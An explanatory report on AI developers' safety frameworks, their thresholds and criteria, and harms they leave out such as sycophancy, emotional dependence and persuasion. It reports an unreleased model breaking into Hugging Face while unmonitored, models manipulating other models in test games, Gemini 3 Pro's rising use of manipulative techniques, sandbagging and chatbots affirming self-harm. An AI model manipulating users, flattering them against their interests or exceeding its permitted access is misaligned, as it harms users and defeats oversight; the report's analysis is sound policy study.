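# Harms outside the categories of AI safety frameworks, and what safety teams can do about them

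## What is a safety framework, and which other teams handle harm from AI models?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names certain severe risks, sets thresholds for them and states what the company must do when a model crosses one. Twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have such a policy. The policies deal mostly with catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds that most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. A minority add other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

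Much of the harm traced to chatbots so far falls outside the frameworks' categories, including flattery that feeds a user's delusions, emotional dependence, sexualised talk with minors and extremist posts. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies, describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Harms like these are sub-catastrophic, meaning that they injure people but fall below the scale at which a framework applies or fail some other criterion for inclusion.

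Developers also employ people to work on harm outside the categories of their safety frameworks. These people mostly work in other teams under different rules, and it is often much less clear when a bad finding from them must delay a release.

### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out the whole sequence. OpenAI tests new models for three kinds of dangerous capability, which it calls "tracked categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Other developers have equivalent categories under different names.

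Suppose OpenAI has a new model nearly ready, and testers want to know whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. They use a version that almost never refuses requests, since a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. Their questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea and acquiring materials to releasing the agent, and include how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. The model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021.

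If the model crosses that line, OpenAI has committed not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company might train the model to refuse, monitor requests automatically and ban users who break the rules. A higher threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

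A test of this sort is a blocking test, because failure stops the release. Many other tests only inform the decision.

The people who run OpenAI's tests send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders who review the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also states that its leadership may act without the advisory group's participation, so the group cannot stop a launch by withholding its advice.

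In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

### Where the frameworks came from

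METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic adopted it first, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 (Zhu, 2026). OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" framework, which it described as "just one piece" of its approach to safety (OpenAI, 2023). It listed bias, hallucination and misuse as matters for its other work. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

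A few days later, the practice became close to an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If no mitigation could keep the risk below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work.

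The Seoul text partly explains why the frameworks are narrow. In it, the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", with thresholds for those risks. Wider social harms appear in a separate list of good practices, where the companies agreed to "prioritize research on societal risks" but not to set thresholds for them.

Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu) signed in Seoul but had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute published its grades in July 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't have one either.

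The documents also change often. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75% of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment. Meta, for instance, changed its listed response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain one. OpenAI meets both requirements with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a lower threshold for severe harm than its *Preparedness Framework*. The severe harms in the *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured,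 or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The death of one user after months of conversation falls well below both thresholds.

### The other functions that deal with harm

OpenAI acknowledges the gap in a footnote to the *Preparedness Framework*, where it writes that its wider "safety stack" covers many harms below the threshold. That stack is a collection of teams and procedures which come in at different points of a model's life. Companies draw the boundaries differently and rename teams often, but the division of labour is roughly this:

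| Function | What it decides | When it acts | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework process | Whether a model crosses a threshold, and whether the safeguards are enough | Before release; during development at the highest threshold | Yes, under a published rule, though executives have the last word |
| Model spec and model behaviour | How the model ought to respond | During training and at each update | Only if the company treats a behaviour test as blocking |
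| Usage policy | What customers may do with the model | Drafting before launch, enforcement after | Not by itself |
| Product review | Whether a launch or update is ready | Shortly before launch | Yes, on whatever grounds the reviewers consider |
| Trust and safety | Which misuse to investigate and which accounts to ban | Mostly after launch | Rarely, since the model is already in use |
| Legal and compliance | Whether the company is meeting its legal duties | Throughout | Usually through advice to executives |

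A model spec is a developer's written statement of how its models are meant to behave. Of all these functions, writing the spec and training models to follow it comes closest to the harms of ordinary conversation. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, clearly falls within its scope. At OpenAI the function was senior enough in 2025 to have its own head, Joanne Jang, whom Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions. But a spec only describes good behaviour, and a developer can still release a model that departs from it. After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that spring, it admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, as Constellation Research reported in *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

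Usage policies are rules for customers. OpenAI, for example, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and can cut off an account that breaks its rules. This works fairly well against users who do wrong, but it is poorly suited to protecting users who are being harmed themselves. Someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot has usually broken no rule, and a ban would be an unsuitable way to help them.

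Product review is a company's usual process for deciding whether something is ready to release. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's reviewers had automated tests, the impressions of expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. This review matters because OpenAI's safety framework does not cover every change to a model. The framework applies to each new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but to an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have grown significantly and unexpectedly. An update that makes a model warmer or more flattering, but no more capable, would not normally qualify, so whether anyone stops it depends on what the product reviewers are looking for.

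Technology companies usually call the teams that detect and respond to abuse of a product "trust and safety" teams. They run automated classifiers, review flagged conversations, investigate influence campaigns and close accounts. OpenAI also has an incident response plan with a deliberately broad scope. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and response teams can then contain the problem and look for its cause. Both the trust and safety teams and the incident plan can deal with harms outside the tracked categories. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026, so this kind of work is continuing. Its weakness is that an incident plan takes effect only after an incident has begun.

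OpenAI argues that this order of events is acceptable for at least some risks, such as influence operations, which it says are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it and how many accounts they control, and testers can't see either in a laboratory. It is weaker for a harm that arises between one user and the model, since testers can simulate a long conversation before launch.

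Legal and compliance staff take part in every stage. At OpenAI, they review whether the company's risk management follows the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department oversees changes to the framework. The company also has to work out which incidents it must report to the authorities. The framework gives lawyers no veto over a launch, though executives presumably listen when they warn of a breach of the law. Where no statute covers a harm, lawyers can mostly just warn about lawsuits.

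### Three things a harm outside the framework may lack

Even if a harm is in no tracked category, someone at the company may have the duty to test for it, the power to block a release over it, or the standing to object. A company can have any one of these without the others, but people tend to treat them as one thing when they say that a framework "ignores" a harm.

A team has a duty to test for a harm before release when doing so is part of its mandate, the set of problems it is responsible for and may use its time and authority to address. A framework creates this duty for its tracked categories because the developer has publicly promised to run the tests. General interest in a problem is much weaker than a duty to test for it. OpenAI employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the 2025 update, but nobody was required to measure it before launch.

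The power to block exists when a bad result stops the release. Even for tracked harms, this power is not absolute. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. But a tracked category does come with a published rule. If a model has crossed a threshold, executives would break a public promise by releasing it without adequate safeguards. There may be no such promise for a harm outside the framework.

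Standing is an employee's recognised right to raise an objection that the company must answer before it goes ahead. OpenAI allows any employee to report a suspected violation of the *Preparedness Framework*, or a concern about how the company is carrying it out, and promises to investigate. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results. These provisions are useful, but they fall short of standing even for a biological risk, because OpenAI does not promise to reply before the launch. They offer even less to an employee worried about emotional dependence, because the framework contains no commitment on that subject and so there is no violation to report.

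A company might test every model for emotional dependence and publish the scores in its system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and known risks), but release the model whatever the scores were. That company has accepted a duty to test but has given nobody the power to block a release. At another company, the chief executive could cancel any launch but sees no reason to, because no team ran the test. An engineer at either company might have noticed the problem months earlier, but nobody was obliged to respond to the engineer's concerns. A new test would help the second company but not the first, where the executives already had the scores.

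## How do the frameworks decide which harms count?

Developers apply two kinds of test when they decide whether a framework should cover a harm. The harm has to be large enough, and it has to come about in a particular way, such as suddenly or by means that did not exist before advanced AI. The second kind of test matters at least as much as the first, because it could exclude a harm regardless of how many people die.

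### The criteria at OpenAI and Meta

The severity threshold at OpenAI, with its thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, is only one of five criteria. Under the version of the *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025, a capability can become a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets all of them:

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would lead to a severe harm.
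- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests of capability whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one believable scenario reaches the severity threshold.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The comparison takes in the scale of the harm, its cost and the kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

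A risk that fails one of these criteria can still become a "research category", which OpenAI studies to prepare for the risk. The five research categories include sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests) and nuclear and radiological weapons. But a research category must also have the potential to contribute to severe harm, so a harm that is too small does not qualify here either.

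In its post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the same revision, it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

OpenAI took some of the list from Meta and credits it in a footnote. Two months earlier, Meta (2025) had published its *Frontier AI Framework* with four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The last two are nearly identical in wording to OpenAI's. Meta defines "catastrophic" as an outcome with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, without giving a number. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but "plausible" partly covers this because the company must be able to define a scenario that it can simulate.

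A second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps all four criteria. Meta acknowledges in it that some catastrophic harms will not meet them all, for example because they "unfold gradually" or can be partly remedied. Meta calls these harms serious and leaves them to its other safety and integrity processes.

### Thresholds in other frameworks and in law

xAI (2025), in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, has no comparable list of criteria. It covers two broad areas, malicious use and loss of control, and sets limits on test scores. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

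xAI measures sycophancy as well, because it thinks that a tendency to flatter might make loss of control more likely. This brings a common cause of harm in ordinary conversation into a safety framework, though only as a warning sign of something else. xAI has set no maximum score for sycophancy, so a bad result would not automatically stop a release.

The same document reproduces the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. The figures are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, and the harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

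- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer one refers to 50 deaths, whereas California also counts serious injuries. This difference may not matter much, since OpenAI gives the figure as one example of a severe harm.

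Despite the lower figure, the middle tier for biological weapons in the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same test as the High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, which is whether the model can help a novice. OpenAI is looking for the same ability whether the possible death toll is 51 or several thousand.

| Document | Date | Scale of harm | Must it be sudden? | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
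| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | "Large scale, devastating"; no figure | Yes, unless irremediable | Cyber; chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | 15 April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, unless irremediable | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Single incident | Weapons; autonomous crime or cyberattack; evading control |
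| xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* | 30 December 2025 | Includes California's definition but is not limited to it | No general rule | Malicious use; loss of control |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Single incident, for those figures | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
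| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Replaced the 2025 version | "Large scale, devastating"; no figure | Yes, unless irremediable | Cyber; chemical and biological; loss of control |

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, used a scale like OpenAI's, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind built its framework around "critical capability levels", which describe what a dangerous model could do but don't specify a number of deaths. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

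### A hypothetical case: one death per ten million users

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and each year contributes to the death of one in every ten million, perhaps by agreeing with despairing people, night after night, that nobody else understands them. With these invented figures, it would contribute to 100 deaths a year, in different homes and on different days.

A hundred deaths is well below OpenAI's "thousands". It is twice California's figure, but that figure covers the victims of a single incident, and each of these incidents has one victim. The case would also have to involve one of the three kinds of conduct in the statute. A lawyer might argue that the worst conversations are conduct that would be murder if a human did it, but most would be very hard to describe that way.

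Now suppose the rate is ten times higher, so that the chatbot contributes to 1,000 deaths a year.

| Test | 100 deaths a year | 1,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severity threshold | Not met | Met within about two years, if deaths add up over time |
| Meta's "catastrophic" | Unclear, since there is no figure | Probably met |
| California's 50 people in a single incident | Not met | Not met |
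| xAI's framework | Relevant only to its sycophancy test | Same |
| Plausible | Probably met | Probably met |
| Measurable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Net new | Depends on how one describes the harm | Same |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not met | Probably not met |

The higher rate matters only for the tests of size, and its effect there depends largely on whether deaths can accumulate over time, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Its definition of severe harm has no time limit and, unlike California's, doesn't mention a single incident. If deaths can accumulate, 100 a year would reach 2,000 after twenty years, and 1,000 a year would reach it after two. Grave injuries also count, so including users who survived a suicide attempt with lasting damage would shorten those times.

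Plausibility is the easiest criterion for this harm to meet. OpenAI requires only an identifiable causal route to a severe harm, and the route from months of encouragement to a suicide is clear enough. Proving that a chatbot contributed to a particular death may be very difficult, especially if the person was already ill, but OpenAI's criterion doesn't require that. Meta's version is slightly stricter because the company must be able to simulate a scenario on the causal route, which testers could do with a long artificial conversation.

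Measurement is harder. If one user in ten million dies each year, researchers would have to follow about 30 million users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death. At the higher rate, they would still need about three million. A company can't do this before a launch, so it would have to measure something else, such as how often the model endorses a delusion. That isn't a fatal objection, since tests of whether a model can help with a biological attack also rely on substitutes instead of waiting for an attack.

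A bigger obstacle is that OpenAI's criterion refers to capabilities. Encouraging a despairing user is better described as a tendency, and a fairly weak model may do it as readily as a strong one. But OpenAI already considers tendencies in two of its research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which refer to a model's "ability and propensity".

Whether the deaths are net new depends almost entirely on how they are described. A cruel partner or an online forum could already drive someone towards suicide in 2021, so described this way, the harm is familiar and the framework excludes it. But nobody in 2021 could hold intimate conversations with a billion people at almost no cost. Under OpenAI's wording, an outcome can be new in its scale or its cost, so the deaths could also count as net new.

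Meta already applies something like the more generous reading to fraud. Its framework lists large-scale loss through scams as a catastrophic outcome, including "pig butchering", in which a swindler fakes a friendship or romance before taking the victim's money. Such scams are familiar and their victims are scattered, but Meta includes them because AI could make them much cheaper or faster to run. An AI that wins people's affection in order to rob them can therefore fall within the framework if it does so on a large enough scale. The framework probably doesn't cover an AI that wins people's affection and leaves them isolated, since there is no criminal and no stolen money.

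The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the hardest for the hypothetical case to meet. Each death is instantaneous and irremediable for the person who dies, but one death is not a severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The relevant outcome is presumably the total, which builds up gradually. If the company noticed the problem in March and corrected the model, it could prevent most of that year's deaths. This is true however high the death rate is, so even with 10,000 deaths a year, the company could correctly describe the harm as gradual and at least partly remediable.

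A company would very likely respond to 10,000 deaths, but it would do so under some other policy or because of lawsuits and public anger.

### How strictly do developers apply the criteria?

Developers use a good deal of judgement in applying the criteria. OpenAI calls its method a "holistic risk assessment" and writes that it "may decide" to track a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm.

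For example, a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement without hurting anyone. A model reaches that threshold when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tracks this capability because faster research could produce new dangers more quickly than the company can find and control them, with consequences it describes as "hard-to-predict". This is a sensible reason to watch the capability, but including it takes a fairly loose reading of a rule that requires an identifiable route to severe harm.

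Meta made a similar allowance when it added loss of control to its framework. It looks for the failure of specific controls, such as its ability to monitor a model in operation, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. It doesn't try to list the possible catastrophes, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. A company could apply the same reasoning to dependence on chatbots by measuring an early failure and assuming that serious harm would follow in some cases. That would be a choice about priorities, which the wording of the criteria doesn't clearly rule out.

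The criteria can also exclude large harms. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to its research categories, even though a nuclear weapon could kill far more people than its threshold requires. It explained that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, and that weapons-makers face other barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. A harm's absence from the tracked categories is therefore poor evidence that the developer thinks it unimportant.

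Even within the tracked categories, the thresholds are less exact than they appear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the biological threshold doesn't specify how many novices a model must be able to help, so it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. The commentary also finds it unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before deciding that its safeguards were good enough. Some people who want much stricter frameworks don't particularly want them to cover more categories. The commentary, for example, accepts the removal of persuasion and says an earlier category for "unknown unknowns" never made sense.

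### Why the bar is so high

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it wants the gravest risks to receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A team that has to both prevent a pandemic and answer every complaint about a chatbot's manner might do neither well. Meta made much the same argument in 2025, writing that it would rather concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks". It also wanted to avoid holding back useful models that posed no catastrophic risk.

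Meta's argument is more convincing as a reason to leave out speculative dangers than as a reason to leave out emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. People have already reported both of these harms, while an AI-assisted pandemic remains a prediction.

A better defence is that some harms happen too suddenly for a company to correct its product in time. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, updating the model afterwards won't undo the release, so testing beforehand may be the company's only chance to act. OpenAI makes a related point, that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. When a harm develops slowly, a company can learn from the early cases and correct its product, so it is reasonable to reserve the most demanding pre-release checks for harms that allow no second attempt.

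The first difficulty with this defence is that some tracked risks may also give warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of a model for biological or cyber attacks is relatively low-stakes if the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and someone would notice. This is only a judgement about what is likely, and it doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download, but it makes the distinction between the two kinds of harm less clear.

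The other difficulty is that a company can correct a gradual harm only if it knows about it. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a billion users, that would be about 90,000 deaths a year even without the chatbot. The 100 deaths in the hypothetical case would raise the total by about 0.1%, too little to notice in national statistics. The company would have to search its own conversations for signs of danger, investigate what happened and be willing to attribute some of the harm to the model. A virus outbreak would attract attention without this work, so slow harms arguably need more deliberate monitoring than sudden ones.

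Both companies say that other processes handle the harms their frameworks leave out. Meta requires a risk review of new launches across the company, and the review must show that risks are sufficiently mitigated. Meta also says that its final decision on deployment may depend on matters beyond the framework. These safeguards may stop a harmful product, but the framework has no threshold for those other matters, so an outsider can't tell in advance how much emotional dependence, for example, Meta's reviewers would tolerate.

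### The 2026 revision of OpenAI's framework

Since August 2026, OpenAI has been planning to revise its framework because of events in categories it already tracks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated its capabilities.

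OpenAI published the plan on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, which Constantin reported as a rewrite, but gave no date. The company had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

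OpenAI described the new approach as broader, meaning that it applies during training as well as after release. The post covers monitoring models, aligning them and securing the systems they run on. It announces no new categories and doesn't mention emotional dependence or other harm to users from ordinary conversation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was apparently still in force in early December 2026, with the same three tracked categories and five criteria. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September. The company's list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November includes an updated model spec but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containing models during research, testing their alignment and protecting against misuse after release.

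## What happened when persuasion left one framework and entered others?

OpenAI treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk for about sixteen months, from December 2023 to April 2025. It then removed persuasion from its framework entirely, though it made nuclear weapons a research category. But Google DeepMind added a similar persuasion category five months later, the European Union's code of practice included one, and xAI adopted the code's list of risks in June 2026.

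### The original category

In its first framework, OpenAI defined persuasion as the risk of a model convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, through fixed text or conversation. It rated models by comparing them with human persuaders. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and a model that could match it would make it possible with almost no human effort.

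| Level | How persuasive the model is | What worried OpenAI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are common | Release allowed |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns | Release allowed |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
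| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to high |

The persuasion category also covered deception and social engineering. OpenAI described its four categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so in 2023 it evidently thought persuasion could lead to one. But it called its thresholds speculative, and its definition of High referred to a country-wide change agent without giving testers an obvious way to recognise one.

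Between May 2024 and February 2025, at least four OpenAI systems reached medium, the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed a release. The earliest was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* rated it borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category.

OpenAI had measured how far GPT-4o's articles and conversations shifted people's political opinions. According to DT Next, the model was no more persuasive overall than professional writers, though it beat them in three of twelve cases. Its conversations shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did, and its audio clips 78% as much as human ones.

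OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* also rated that model medium for persuasion. To test deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, OpenAI used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Human graders rated the persuasiveness of replies from people and models in 3,000 evaluations. The *deep research system card* reported that a reply from any of OpenAI's recent models had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI still rated deep research medium, partly because the tool was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign.

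OpenAI also ran two games in which one model tried to manipulate another. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to trick the other player into saying a codeword without making that player suspicious, and GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time. These games are easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence of what would work on a person because the target is a chatbot.

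OpenAI seems to have had its own doubts about how it assessed persuasion. In both the deep research and GPT-4.5 cards, it wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on how someone personalises a message, distributes it and presents it over time. It added that the influence operations it had detected often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". This was a good reason to design longer tests with human participants, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category less than seven weeks after publishing the GPT-4.5 card.

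### OpenAI's case for removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes in full OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its five criteria for inclusion, without specifying which it failed, and argued that many of the remedies lie with society. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

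OpenAI said three other processes would cover persuasion. Its model spec prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, its usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*).

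OpenAI was already doing much of this. The GPT-4.5 card had listed training on political persuasion tasks and investigations of influence operations among the company's existing safeguards. The main change was that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It also dropped the threshold at which a bad result would have blocked a launch.

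Since then, OpenAI has had no persuasion scale to apply in its system cards. The GPT-5 system card explains why the company was treating one version as High for biological and chemical risk, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. The framework ratings don't show whether either model is more persuasive than GPT-4.5.

### The objections

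Mowshowitz accepts that other teams at OpenAI, and society at large, should deal with persuasion at the medium level, but not at higher levels. If a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, he argues, society could not cope, however it responded. He also thinks persuasion could be impossible to remedy in practice, because persuaded people may not want it undone. A model at the Critical level might even convince its testers that it was harmless.

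This is a strong argument against dropping the subject completely. OpenAI itself had described Critical persuasion as a means of controlling nation-states, and it is hard to see how that would not be a severe harm. It is a weaker argument for keeping persuasion as a tracked category, since OpenAI had no evidence that any model was close to Critical. But persuasion looks like a natural candidate for a research category, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't address why it was left out.

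Goldman and Kahn also quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worried about companies demoting risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The timing fits her concern, because several models had reached medium and the next level would have blocked a release. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had lost confidence in its tests.

An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous" than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also be good for people. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that scores well on a persuasion test may therefore be dangerous, useful or both, which makes it hard to choose a score that should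 stop a launch.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, complained that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". She may well be right, but the 2023 persuasion category would have done little to protect them, because its High level was about changing a country. OpenAI released models rated medium, and a chatbot that could isolate a lonely teenager from their family might easily have received that rating.

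### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's new category on 22 September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the category's threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests for this (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

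Google assesses a new frontier model against the level before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reached the level, Google would have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. An internal governance body would have to approve that case before release. Reaching the level can therefore block a launch, although Google labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

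Google's view of the risk is close to OpenAI's. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google writes that manipulation would do its damage relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. But Google treats these points as reasons to avoid very costly protection against model theft, and it still tests for manipulation. The same version introduces lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these levels for weapons and misalignment, where a model pursues outcomes nobody intended, but not for manipulation.

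Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on 610 people in the UK, recruited through an online platform. Google first measured their views on a topic. Then 421 of them talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a particular position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against. Google then measured both groups' views again and checked whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

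The chatbots beat the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither came near Google's alert threshold, the point at which the company checks more closely whether a model is approaching the level.

A separate test measured how often the model used manipulative techniques, whether or not they worked. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. This result is closer to what could go wrong for an ordinary user than anything in the study of 610 people. But Google defines the level by misuse and effectiveness, so it relied mainly on the human study to conclude that the model had not reached it. Google promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further safeguards.

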